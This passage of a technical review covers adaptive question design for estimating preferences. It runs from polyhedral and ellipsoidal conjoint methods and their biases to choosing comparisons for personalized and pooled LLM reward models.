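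Arora and Huber (2001) showed that such questionnaires can also improve hierarchical Bayes estimates. Sandor and Wedel (2001) added *cycling*, which rotates the levels of an attribute, and allowed for uncertainty about the pretest by averaging the determinant over a prior distribution of weights. Averaging guards against choosing questions that suit only a wrong guess of the weights. Suppose there is one attribute and the analyst believes its weight is 1. The best question then has a difference of 2.4 in that attribute. If the weight is really 3, the choice is almost certain, and the question provides less than a tenth of the information that a difference of 0.8 would have given.

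Toubia and his co-authors call these methods *aggregate customization* because everyone gets questions tuned to the average person. Someone with unusual weights will find many of the questions easy, and her answers to easy questions reveal little about how unusual her weights are.

### The polyhedral method

The alternative is adaptive question design, which chooses each question based on the same person's earlier answers. Johnson's interviews had done this with graded comparisons since the 1980s, and Toubia and his colleagues developed a geometric method for choices. For example, suppose a shopper values a long zoom and low weight at somewhere between $0 and $300 each.

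1. *Find the feasible set.* The shopper has chosen a heavy camera with a long zoom over a light one with a short zoom at the same price. If she made no mistake, the zoom is worth at least as much to her as the low weight. On a graph with the zoom's value on one axis and the low weight's value on the other, the possible pairs filled a square, and now only a triangle is left. With many attributes, this region is a polyhedron.
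2. *Find its analytic center.* This is the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the boundaries. In the example it lies at $200 for the zoom and $100 for the low weight, and it serves as a working estimate.
3. *Find the longest axis.* The method approximates the region with an ellipsoid around the center. Here the long axis runs in the direction in which both values rise together, and it meets the edges of the triangle at ($300, $200) and ($100, $0). These are two very different shoppers who would both have given the same answer so far.
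4. *Find a product for each endpoint.* The method works out what each of these two shoppers would buy on a fixed budget if every feature cost what the center says it is worth. With a budget of $300, they can afford either the zoom and the low weight together, at $200 + $100, or a $300 discount. The first shopper takes the two features, which are worth $500 to her. The second takes the discount.

The next question is therefore a choice between a light camera with a long zoom and a heavy camera with a short zoom for $300 less. A person with the center's values would like both equally, so the line separating the two possible answers passes through the center. In this example, it cuts the triangle exactly in half.

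The direction of the cut also matters. The analyst could instead offer the long zoom against low weight and a $100 discount, a comparison that also cuts through the center of the triangle and splits it 44 to 56. But if the shopper picked the second camera, the combined value of the two features could still be anything from $0 to $600. Cutting across the longest axis reduces uncertainty where it is greatest, which is why Toubia and his co-authors call the method an individual-level analogue of D-efficiency.

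When each question has four options, the method uses the two longest axes and finds a product for each of their four endpoints. It draws the budget at random, up to 30 times, until all four products are different. Only a person at the center would find the options equally good, so most respondents have a clear favourite. The questions therefore needn't be tiring, even though their answers are hard to predict.

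Each cut is made as if the answer were correct, so one mistaken answer can exclude a person's true part-worths (see the next section). Toubia and his co-authors therefore separate question selection from estimation, so an analyst can choose questions with the polyhedron and estimate part-worths with hierarchical Bayes.

### Where polyhedral questions helped

They tested the method on simulated respondents, with 1,000 in each condition. Each respondent answered 16 questions, and each question offered four products that varied in four attributes with four levels each. When products differ in only one attribute, the average respondent picks the best level over the worst 99.8% of the time in the accurate conditions and 73% in the noisy ones. The variance of the part-worths across people was either three times or half their average size. The table shows the error in the part-worths under hierarchical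 Bayes, as a fraction of the average part-worth.

| Answers and heterogeneity | Polyhedral | Random | Orthogonal | Tuned to a pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, high | .570 | .595 | .815 | .611 |
| Accurate, low | .418 | .446 | .692 | .769 |
| Noisy, high | .928 | .892 | .904 | .883 |
| Noisy, low | 1.033 | 1.027 | .964 | 1.018 |

When answers were accurate, polyhedral questions gave the lowest error, with random questions close behind and orthogonal questions much worse. Orthogonal questions did best when answers were noisy and people had similar preferences. Toubia and colleagues give two reasons why random questions did well. First, the orthogonal design assumes part-worths of zero, which is far from the truth when preferences are strong. Second, random questions differ between respondents, so together they give hierarchical Bayes more information about the population than one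 fixed questionnaire does.

The small gain over random questions almost disappears when the estimates are used to predict choices. With accurate answers and high heterogeneity, estimates from polyhedral questions correctly predicted a respondent's favourite among new products 62.6% of the time, compared with 62.7% for estimates from random questions.

Question choice mattered far more without a population prior. When the team estimated each person's part-worths by the analytic center alone, which uses only that person's answers, the error in that condition was .542 with polyhedral questions and .812 with random ones, and the hit rates were 63.6% and 58.4%. A prior and a good question design can partly substitute for each other, since both fill in what answers to a few arbitrary questions leave open. A developer who already has a good prior should therefore expect less benefit from adaptive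 questions than one who fits each user alone.

Real respondents may fall between the simulated extremes. Toubia and his co-authors tested the method in a web survey about executive education, where 354 people each answered 12 questions that offered four programmes. The estimated strength of their preferences averaged 1.5, compared with 0.5 in the noisy simulations and 3.0 in the accurate ones. As intended, the answers were hard to predict. Estimates from earlier answers matched later ones about a quarter of the time, as guessing would. But random clicking would have produced the same match rate, and everyone got polyhedral questions, so the survey shows that the method is practical but not that it beats the alternatives.

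In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), Toubia, Simester, Hauser and Dahan field-tested an earlier version of polyhedral questions against a fixed efficient questionnaire and Johnson's adaptive interview. They questioned 330 people about laptop bags, then gave them $100 to spend on a real bag and let them keep the change. The results favoured the polyhedral questions. This is better evidence than a simulation because people were spending money. However, respondents also indicated how strongly they preferred one bag, and the advantage may be different when they only pick one. The same method also failed to improve on direct ratings in Netzer and Srinivasan's camera study.

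### From polyhedra to ellipsoids

*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) keeps the geometric approach but allows for mistaken answers. It represents the belief about a person's weights as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, whose contours are ellipsoids. An answer moves and shrinks the ellipsoid without ruling out any weights. Approximating the updated belief as normal after each answer keeps the calculation fast.

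For a question with difference d, two numbers determine how much the ellipsoid will shrink on average. One is the expected utility difference, m = μ · d, and the other is the uncertainty about that difference, s² = dᵀ Σ d. An answer gives direct evidence only about w · d. If it reduces the variance of w · d from s² to v, the determinant of the covariance matrix falls by the same factor, v/s². Averaging over the two possible answers gives these reductions:

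| | s² = 1 | s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0, balanced | 17% | 37% |
| m = 2, one-sided | 10% | 29% |

One of the polyhedral method's guidelines, cutting through the center, makes m small, and the other, cutting across the longest axis, makes s² large. When they conflict, the better question is the one that reduces the determinant more. In the table, a one-sided question about something very uncertain reduces it by 29%, compared with only 17% for a balanced question about something better known.

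In Sauré and Vielma's simulations, the ellipsoidal method remained effective with noisy answers, which make the polyhedral method less effective. Noisy answers are the more relevant case for chatbots if people compare long texts less consistently than short lists of product features.

### Choosing comparisons for a pooled reward model

Developers of reward models must also choose which comparisons to ask when they have more pairs of responses than they can afford to label. Shen, Sun and Ton apply the information formula to the last layer of a reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of learned features. They train a model on the labels collected so far, score the unlabelled pairs, send the best batch to annotators, and retrain the model. They compare eight scoring rules. The four below show the main differences, where p̂ is the probability predicted by the current model.

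| Rule | What it maximizes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Closeness of p̂ to 0.5 | How much the responses differ |
| Maximum difference | The predicted gap in reward | Whether the answer is already predictable |
| Design matrix | det Σ d dᵀ | The choice probabilities |
| D-optimal | det Σ p̂(1 − p̂) d dᵀ | Answers collected earlier |

The entropy rule considers only utility balance, so it would give its top score to a pair of identical responses. It can also fill a batch with near-duplicates because it scores each pair separately. The determinant rules avoid near-duplicates because a second question in the same direction adds less to the determinant than one in a new direction. Another version of the D-optimal rule adds the information from earlier answers before taking the determinant.

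Shen and colleagues found that the two versions of the D-optimal rule performed best and most consistently in tests on two data sets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) supports the same choice with a theoretical argument that a design ignoring the choice probabilities may not be optimal. Its method jointly chooses the conversation and the person who will label it.

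Shen et al. also gained efficiency by comparing responses to different prompts. Such a comparison determines the constant c(x), which ordinary comparisons cannot, and lets the two responses differ in more ways. An annotator with clear instructions can perhaps judge whether a recipe answers its prompt better than a tax explanation answers its own, but it is much stranger to ask a user which of the two better suits their personal taste.

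All this concerns a single reward model for everybody. Its developer can spread thousands of questions over many annotators, and a bad batch costs some money. With one user and only ten questions, the early questions have to be chosen with almost no data about that user.

### Choosing comparisons for one user

Shenfeld and colleagues choose questions for an individual by a rule close to the ellipsoidal method. After each answer they refit the user's weights and calculate

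H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where I is now the identity matrix, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and the sum runs over the questions asked so far. H is the information from the answers plus the information in a prior centred on zero, so its inverse approximates the covariance of the weights. The next question is the pair with the largest dᵀ H⁻¹ d, which is s² in the notation above. Among all differences of a given size, the largest value lies along the longest axis of the ellipsoid. The system then looks for one response at each end of that axis, with features ν/2 and −ν/2, where ν is the direction of the axis.

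This rule leaves out m, so it doesn't favor balanced questions. This does little harm early on, as the right-hand column of the table of reductions shows. Once the remaining uncertainty is small, a one-sided question loses a larger share of its value (10% against 17%), and a rule that also used m would do better.

With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. In another simulation, personalized responses beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so most of the benefit came early. In the study with real volunteers, everyone received chosen questions, so we can't tell from its win rate whether random questions would have done as well.

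Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, plan all the questions before the user answers any. Since they know nothing about the user yet, they treat all options as equally likely to be chosen, as in an orthogonal design. For two options and a normal prior centred on zero, the average probability of choosing each option is exactly one half. They then train several generators together to produce options that are as informative as possible when shown side by side.

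But the information depends on the average of p(1 − p), which is less than 0.25 whenever the weights are uncertain. It is 0.21 when s² is 1 and 0.15 when s² is 4. Doubling the difference between two options raises s² from 1 to 4. This roughly triples the expected information, but the approximation gives a fourfold increase. The method therefore tends to favour extreme options a little too strongly.

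Schacht and his co-authors tested it mainly on images, with artificial preferences and with GPT-4.1-mini as the user. It needed fewer questions than random selection. They also used it to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write the image-generation prompts. Nobody has yet shown the same gain over random selection with real people reading text.

### Asking about criteria instead of responses

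*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a method that asks new users to rate properties of a response directly. CAPE has a list of 15 criteria for each task, such as humour or formal definitions. It asks about five, one at a time, and predicts the user's opinion of the other ten from correlations among earlier users' opinions. These are self-explicated questions rather than comparisons, but the problem of choosing them is the same.

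One of its rules picks the criterion with the most uncertain weight. Another picks the criterion whose rating would most reduce uncertainty about the whole profile. Suppose the weights on worked examples and on steps each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, while the weight on humour has variance 1.2 and is uncorrelated with both. A rating has an error variance of 0.5. The first rule picks humour, which lowers the total variance by 1.2²/1.7 = 0.85. The second picks examples, which lowers it by 1/1.5 + 0.6²/1.5 = 0.91, because the rating also reduces uncertainty about the weight on steps.

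The tests used medical, mathematical, common-sense and social problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. A typical user cared about only two to four criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses from the predicted profiles and judged how well they suited each user. On the scoring scale, 0% is the score of a response written without any knowledge of the user's preferences, and 100% is the score of one written from the user's complete true profile.

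CAPE scored between 77% and 87% in the four domains. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored between 55% and 76%, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions. A baseline that asked no questions and assigned everyone the average preferences of earlier users for that task scored between 72% and 82%. CAPE's five questions improved on that baseline by only four to six points.

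Most of that gain came from the correlations. Without them, asking more questions barely improved on the population average. Choosing the questions well mattered less, because five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones.

Saving one question in six is a much smaller gain than Shenfeld and his co-authors found, probably partly because the methods differ in two ways. First, CAPE starts from a strong population prior, while theirs shrinks weights toward zero. In the polyhedral simulation, too, question choice mattered most without a prior. Second, CAPE asks about criteria, so even a random question gives clear evidence about one of them, whereas a random pair of responses may hardly differ in anything the user cares about.

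Ratings also leave less room for adaptation in principle. In a linear model with normal errors, an answer moves the estimates, but the variances afterwards are the same whatever the answer was, so an analyst could fix the best sequence in advance. With choices, the information depends on p and hence on the weights, which earlier answers help to estimate. (Bose and colleagues use a model whose variances do depend on the answers, and two users who answered a question differently got different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time.)

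### Building a question out of text

A survey designer can ask about a cheap, heavy camera with a long zoom just by describing it, but a developer who needs a long answer with little detail has to find or make one.

In the example of length and detail again, the differences in the two have a correlation of 0.9. The information a comparison gives about w_L − w_D, the contrast between the two weights, is proportional to (length difference − detail difference)². This square averages 0.2 over pairs of sampled responses. The best of 100 independent pairs would have about 1.5, seven to eight times as much. A designer who could make one response longer by one unit and less detailed by one unit would get 4, which is 20 times the average. Selecting from a pool recovers a good part of what a survey designer gets without a search, but the computer has to write and score 200 responses for one question.

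A developer can avoid that delay by preparing a bank of questions in advance. A bank of 100 prompts with four responses each contains 600 pairs, and once a model has scored the responses, finding the best pair for a user takes only matrix arithmetic. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses such a bank for interface screens. Earlier users have compared the pairs, and as a new user answers, the method uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to earlier users whose answers were similar. The method needs no list of features, but each earlier user is in effect a segment in a finite mixture, so it can't describe anyone whose tastes lie outside the range of those users.

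Generating the pair is more flexible, as in the work of Shenfeld and Schacht, but language models rarely change one property alone, so the two responses may not differ as intended. The user's answer is still valid if the developer scores the responses actually shown and uses those scores as d, though the question is less informative than planned. An unintended difference in an unmeasured attribute is worse, because the estimate will attribute its effect to the measured ones.

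The prompt also limits which comparisons the system can ask. A questionnaire can use any prompt in the bank, but during ordinary use the user chooses the prompt, and the system can't learn about their taste in code from a request for a condolence note. It can only choose the most informative pair of responses to that request. One of the two responses may also suit the user badly, because a pair from opposite ends of the longest axis is deliberately extreme.

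None of these criteria account for reading time. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, while two 100-word answers take 50 seconds. The longer pair therefore has to provide three times as much information to be as useful per minute of reading.

A developer may not need to learn the user's weights. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) generates a pool of responses to the user's prompt, asks for her preference between pairs from that pool, and returns one of them. If none of the responses is funny, a question about her taste for humour would be wasted, however uncertain that weight is. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also looks for the best option. It samples pairs in proportion to the variance of the answers, so a 50/50 pair gets nearly three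 times as many comparisons as a 90/10 pair. Looking only for the best response saves questions on the present request, but the developer may learn little about attributes that matter for the next one. A system that will serve the same person for months therefore has more reason to learn her weights.

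## Errors and bias created by adaptive questions

When a system chooses each question based on earlier answers, errors in those answers also affect what it asks next. An early mistake can keep the estimate away from a person's true weights for the rest of the questionnaire. Errors can bias the estimates even if they average out to zero.

### One wrong answer

The polyhedral method keeps only the weights that agree with every answer so far. In the last section's example, a long zoom and low weight were each worth between $0 and $300 to a shopper. Suppose the zoom is actually worth $120 to her and low weight $200, but she misreads the screen and picks the heavy camera with the long zoom. The method then discards every pair of values in which low weight is worth more than the zoom, including the true pair. Even if she makes no more mistakes, the estimate can get no closer than $160 for each.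 Her later answers won't reveal the mistake by contradicting it, because each question splits the remaining region and any answer leaves part of it. Someone who picks the better option 80% of the time has an 11% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake.

In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) repaired this by treating each answer as probably right. They assumed a respondent picks the best option with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If that probability is 80%, the shopper's mistake leaves a 20% probability on the half of the square that contains her true values. Two later correct answers to the same comparison would raise it to 80%.

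The belief is now a mixture of polyhedra, one for each set of answers that might be correct. The number of polyhedra doubles with every question and reaches 65,536 after sixteen questions, so the software concentrates on the most probable ones when time is short. The method also assumes a fixed error rate, which is unrealistic because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. But the simulated respondents followed the logit model, which reproduces this pattern, and accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of assumed error rates.

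The team's other fix replaces the uniform prior with an informative one, built from nested boxes that approximate a normal distribution. The table shows the errors in the part-worths, as a fraction of their average size, after eight questions with four products each. All the estimates come from hierarchical Bayes.

| Answers and heterogeneity | Original polyhedral | With response error | With response error and prior | Tuned to a pretest |
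|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, high | .497 | .487 | .448 | .514 |
| Accurate, low | .441 | .438 | .392 | .404 |
| Noisy, high | .599 | .586 | .584 | .610 |
| Noisy, low | .630 | .612 | .595 | .597 |

Allowing for response error when choosing questions lowered the error by 3% at most. The prior helped more, especially when answers were accurate, but it approximated the distribution the simulation drew its respondents from, which a real analyst wouldn't know. Allowing for response error matters more in estimation. With the original questions, the error in the last row was .877 when the estimate treated every answer as certain and .708 when it allowed for mistakes.

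For the field study, Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A manufacturer of wine closures wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps. Each person made two sets of ten choices, each set designed by a different method, and later ranked six cases of wine. In the United States and New Zealand, one person in 200 won a case worth $100, chosen according to their ranking. The ranking was hypothetical in Australia.

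In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was .468 for the original polyhedral questions and .430 for orthogonal ones. It was .483 for questions that allowed for response error and .449 for questions tuned to a pretest. In the United States, the correlations for these last two types were .300 and .293. Neither advantage was quite significant at the 5% level across all the panels that tested it. The study wasn't designed to compare the questions that allowed for response error with the original polyhedral ones, but a programming error assigned 204 Australians to that comparison. The questions that allowed for error did better, but not significantly. The study therefore gives some support to adaptive questions but little evidence that allowing for response error improves them.

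### How balanced questions select for errors

Errors can cause bias even when the analyst allows for them. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) uses a two-attribute example to explain this problem in Johnson's adaptive interview. In that interview, respondents grade how strongly they prefer one product to another, and the software looks for pairs that seem equally good.

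Suppose a long zoom is worth 40 points to a shopper and low weight is worth 30. She first compares the two, and the correct answer is +10 in favour of the zoom. Her answer has an error of +30 or −30, with equal probability. The second question is about the value of whichever attribute seems to be worth less, because that makes the more balanced question. Suppose she answers it without error, and the analyst works out the other value from her first answer.

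| First answer | Second question and answer | Estimate for zoom | Estimate for low weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | Low weight: 30 | 70 | 30 |
| −20 | Zoom: 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | | 55 | 45 |

Both averages are 15 points too high, although her errors average zero. If the second question had always been about the zoom, the average estimates would have been correct. For an error e with any distribution that has a mean of zero, and true values w_1 > w_2, the bias is

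E[ e × 1(e > w_2 − w_1) ]

where the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This amount is the same for both attributes, so it inflates the smaller one proportionally more. Here low weight gains 50% and the zoom 37.5%, and their ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.22. Rescaling the weights can't correct a ratio.

Hauser and Toubia call this a *winner's curse*, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth. The question that looks most balanced out of many probably does so partly because of errors in earlier answers. The respondent's preference then tends to be stronger than predicted, and the estimates become more extreme to fit it.

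In an illustrative simulation, 1,000 identical respondents each answered 20 questions about a laptop bag with ten attributes. The average estimate for an attribute worth 10 was 11.8, and for one worth 100 it was 111.6. Price had a small weight, so its estimate rose by a larger percentage than most. As a result, the estimates understated willingness to pay by about 5.6% overall. For the bag's protective boot, the estimate was $142 instead of the true $150, so a firm that could add the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out. Keeping the same questions but drawing new response errors removed the bias, which is good evidence that choosing questions based on earlier errors had caused it.

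The difference was larger among real people. In the laptop-bag experiment, average weights were 42% larger for the 80 respondents who answered adaptive questions than for the 88 who answered fixed ones. The winner's curse probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two groups consisted of different people, and respondents may also spread their answers over the whole rating scale when the pairs are nearly equal. These data showed no statistically significant tendency for small weights to be inflated proportionally more than large ones.

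Balance also helps less with graded answers, because the information in a graded answer doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p) that favours balanced choices. Hauser and Toubia calculated that the adaptive questions in their simulation were 26.5% less efficient than an orthogonal design. In the laptop-bag data, response errors were 16% larger with adaptive questions.

### Why shrinkage did not remove the bias

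Adaptive questions can also bias the estimated population mean, so shrinking each person's estimates toward it may not correct the problem. Suppose two shoppers answer without error. One values the zoom at 60 and low weight at 20, and the other has the opposite values, so the average is 40 for each attribute. The first question asks how much more they value the zoom than low weight, and they answer +40 and −40. The interview then asks each shopper about the attribute they value less, and both answer 20. A single regression on all four answers estimates 20 for each attribute, half the true average.

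Differences between people cause this downward bias, unlike the winner's curse, which is an upward bias caused by response errors. In a simulation with varied respondents, a single regression for everybody gave average weights 41% lower than it did with orthogonal questions. Hauser and Toubia found that hierarchical Bayes also underestimated the population means. They warn against hoping that the two biases will cancel, and recommend polyhedral questions for graded answers, or choice questions if the researcher wants balanced questions.

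They also simulated polyhedral choice questions and found no significant difference in relative bias from orthogonal questions. This is reassuring about trade-offs, but they normalized the weights first, so the simulation could not detect bias in the weights' scale. That scale matters when a developer trains a model on the reward.

### When the selection rule can be ignored

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the way an analyst chose the questions is irrelevant to estimation once the data are in. They relied on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything the data reveal about the weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the weights. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to choices. The probability of a whole interview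 is

Π_t Q(question t | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer t | question t, w)

The selection rule Q depends only on what the system has recorded, so its value is the same for all weights w. It therefore cancels when we compare two sets of weights or apply Bayes' theorem, but only if the likelihood includes every answer that influenced a question.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they average over different things. The shopper who answered +40 and 30 values the zoom at 40, but another shopper, who values the zoom at 100 and low weight at 30, would give the same answers if her error were −30. Hauser and Toubia fix the first shopper's true values and average over the errors she might make, which gives an average estimate of 55 for the zoom instead of 40. Liu et al. fix the answers and average over the shoppers who could have given them. If both kinds of shopper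 are equally common, the best estimate of the zoom's value is (40 + 100)/2 = 70, which is also the least-squares estimate. If nobody values the zoom at 100, the best estimate is 40, and a good population prior would supply that information.

Including every answer therefore doesn't remove the bias that Hauser and Toubia found in least squares. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* reports that the laptop-bag simulation left out the opening ratings that had helped to choose the questions. But the simulations that isolated the winner's curse used the interview software's own estimates, which included those ratings, and still showed a bias of 4.2 points on weights averaging about 50. Danaf and colleagues explain that estimates from complete data can be biased in small samples and still converge on the true values as data accumulate. Ten questions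 are too few for that convergence to help, since the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulation grew over roughly the first 20.

The papers disagree about shrinkage, and Liu and colleagues have the better argument. For the two shoppers who made no errors, combining each person's own two answers gives weights of 60 and 20 for one and 20 and 60 for the other, so the averages are correct. The single regression failed because it assumed everyone had the same weights. Danaf and colleagues attribute the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulation to the missing ratings, which probably also explain the hierarchical Bayes result. With complete data and the correct prior, the posterior means average out to the population mean under any rule for selecting questions.

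### Dropping early answers

The likelihood must include every answer, but a developer can easily break this condition. A system might keep only a user's latest comparisons, or use an opening questionnaire to choose later questions and then discard its answers. The remaining questions then carry information about the user that the model ignores. A mixed logit assumes that people's weights are independent of the features they see, which is false if only those who liked worked examples early on see elaborate ones later.

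Danaf and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 simulated people choosing among monthly travel plans. The first two menus were random, and a recommender chose the next fourteen based on each person's earlier choices. The table compares estimates from all the menus up to a given point with estimates that leave out the two random menus. In the sample, the true average weight on public transport was 1.00, and the true variance in how much people liked having any plan at all was 1.01.

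| Last menu used | Average, all menus | Average, first two dropped | Variance, all menus | Variance, first two dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.91 | 1.12 | 50.96 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

The estimated average recovered fairly quickly, but the estimated variance was still too high after fourteen menus. An inflated variance would make a population prior too wide, so it would shrink new users' weights too little toward the average. *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models* (Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, 2023) offers a correction that uses non-personalized options when the full history is unavailable. It recovers the average weights, but correct variances require a further calculation.

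The argument applies equally to reward models, but these measurements come from simulated travel choices, and the bias could be much larger or smaller for text. Shenfeld and colleagues' method avoids the problem while a user is answering, because it refits that user's weights to all their answers so far.

### When the reward model is wrong

The selection rule cancels even when the model of the answers is wrong, but the estimates can then depend on which questions are asked. For the man who likes detail but dislikes length, leaving out length gave a fitted weight on detail of 0.55, because each extra unit of detail usually came with 0.9 units of length. If the adaptive rule favours pairs in which each extra unit of detail comes with 1.6 units of length, the fitted weight falls to 0.2, and more pairs of that kind make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Two users with identical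 tastes can also end up with different weights if an early error leads the system to show them different kinds of pairs.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) provides more general evidence than this calculated example. It found that adaptive questions tend to produce bias when the model is misspecified, and that the bias is smaller when the model assumes noisier answers. A developer who is unsure of the features could therefore assume more response error than the data suggest, though learning would then be slower.

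### Reusing the answers in a pooled model

Developers may want to train a pooled reward model on comparisons that they first collected to personalize responses. Suppose everyone gives length a weight of −1 per hundred words, while a worked example is worth 1 to half the users and 3 to the rest. After a few questions the system knows each user's type and asks perfectly balanced questions. It offers the first group an example at the cost of 100 extra words, and the second group an example at the cost of 300. Everyone is indifferent, so each option wins half the time. A pooled logit model fitted to these answers must satisfy

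w_E + w_L = 0 and w_E + 3w_L = 0

so both weights are zero. The model finds that nobody cares about examples or length, although everybody does. Real logs would also contain the earlier, less balanced questions, so the damage would be smaller. Hauser and Toubia's 41% is a measurement of the same effect, but with graded answers and simulated buyers.

Adaptive selection can also expose errors that would otherwise cancel. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes language models that stand in for human annotators. Suppose such a judge favours long answers too much for coding prompts and too little for letters. These errors may cancel over a balanced set of prompts, but if most of the selected comparisons are about code, the reward model learns to favour length. The paper derives this effect and proposes choosing comparisons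 that help separate human preferences from the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena votes, with 17 judges, this method lowered the estimated loss from using the learned reward by an average of 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignored the overlap between preferences and bias. Errors could also fail to cancel when a developer reuses one group's answers for another, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

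*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects preference data by active learning, and releases the data with a warning that the method may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges. Anyone who releases adaptively collected answers from individual users should include user identifiers, the order of the questions and all the earlier answers, so that others can fit a hierarchical model and average its individual weights. A simpler safeguard is to ask every user a few randomly chosen questions and fit the pooled model only to those answers.

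### Stopping when the system is confident

Stopping early is also a selection rule, so it cancels from the likelihood if it depends only on recorded answers. Suppose half of users like worked examples and pick them 70% of the time, while the others pick them 30% of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds of the type it favors by 7/3. A system that stops when one type is at least 95% probable will stop when one option leads by four choices, which makes the corresponding type 96.7% probable. The system needs about nine answers on average and puts 3.3% of users in the wrong group, which matches the stated probability.

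If people choose according to their taste only 60% of the time, the system still reports 96.7% confidence but is wrong about 16.5% of users. Someone with no preference will also reach a lead of four, after 16 answers on average, and the system will report the same confidence. A fixed questionnaire based on the same wrong model would also produce overconfident estimates, but it might continue long enough for later answers to reduce the lead.

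Simple averages can be biased even when the stopping rule uses only recorded answers. Suppose a developer shows each user a new layout and asks a second time only if the user liked it. If everyone likes it half the time at random, half the users score 0%, a quarter 50% and a quarter 100%, so the average score is 37.5%. Pooling all the answers gives the correct 50%. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that sample means are biased downward under a broad class of rules that collect more data where early results look good.

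These stopping figures are calculated, and Shenfeld and colleagues' study can't test them because every volunteer answered the same number of questions. In ordinary use, people also decide when to stop. If a user leaves because both answers were far too long, her departure depends on her weights in a way her recorded choices don't capture, so the developer can no longer ignore the stopping rule.

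## When people's answers depart from the model

The logit model assumes that a person applies the same weights in every comparison, that a good attribute can make up for a bad one, and that the errors in different answers are unrelated. Anyone who uses the weights to predict behaviour also assumes that people choose in a survey as they would in ordinary life. Marketing researchers have tested most of these assumptions, and some of the violations they found are likely to be worse for text than for cameras.

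### Answers with nothing at stake

A respondent in an ordinary conjoint survey can choose a $500 camera without spending anything. *Incentive alignment* gives her answers consequences. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) presents a way to do this with only one real product, in this case an iPod package.

1. The respondent makes her choices, and the analyst estimates from them how much the product is worth to her.
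2. The analyst draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the estimate, she buys the product at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose a camera is worth $430 to her. If she answers as though it were worth $500, she may have to buy it for $480. If she answers as though it were worth $350, she may miss the chance to buy it for $400. Her answers determine whether she buys but not what she pays, so her best strategy is to answer truthfully.

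Ding found that this procedure predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint survey. But respondents find it hard to understand, so *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes an alternative for researchers who have several versions of the product to give away. This method infers how each respondent would rank the versions from her answers, and it also predicted much better than hypothetical choices did. *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* confirmed the benefit of real stakes in two studies that checked predictions immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Having respondents barter products with each other predicted better still, but demanded more of them.

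The smartwatch study described earlier provides similar evidence. The survey with a prize at stake predicted later choices much better than the survey without one, but the prize survey also had more realistic images, so the prize may account for only part of the difference.

Paid annotators, like shoppers making hypothetical purchases, don't receive what they choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had some interest in the content. But they earned $14 an hour whichever answer they picked, and their choices didn't affect their own assistants.

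A user comparing two answers in her own chat has more at stake, because she will have to work with the one she picks. But the effect on her future answers is small and hard to see, and she may click on anything to get back to her task. She may also have a reason to exaggerate. If she wants slightly shorter answers and the system adapts slowly, she can speed it up by always picking the shorter one, and the system will then overestimate how much she dislikes length. Ding's procedure discourages exaggeration by making it expensive.

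A developer could measure the effect of stakes by telling a random half of users that their comparisons will set their assistant's style for the next month, and then using the comparisons that way. The developer would then check whether the weights estimated for these users predict their later choices better than the other half's weights predict theirs.

### Practice, fatigue and drift

Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, looked for signs of fatigue in 21 commercial studies with 8 to 20 choice tasks per person. Each respondent had a different set of questions, so Johnson and Orme could estimate average part-worths from everybody's first task, then from everybody's second task, and so on. To measure reliability, they split the respondents randomly in half and took the squared correlation between the two halves' estimates. In the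 eight largest studies with at least ten tasks, this squared correlation averaged 0.724 over the first five tasks and 0.737 over the next five.

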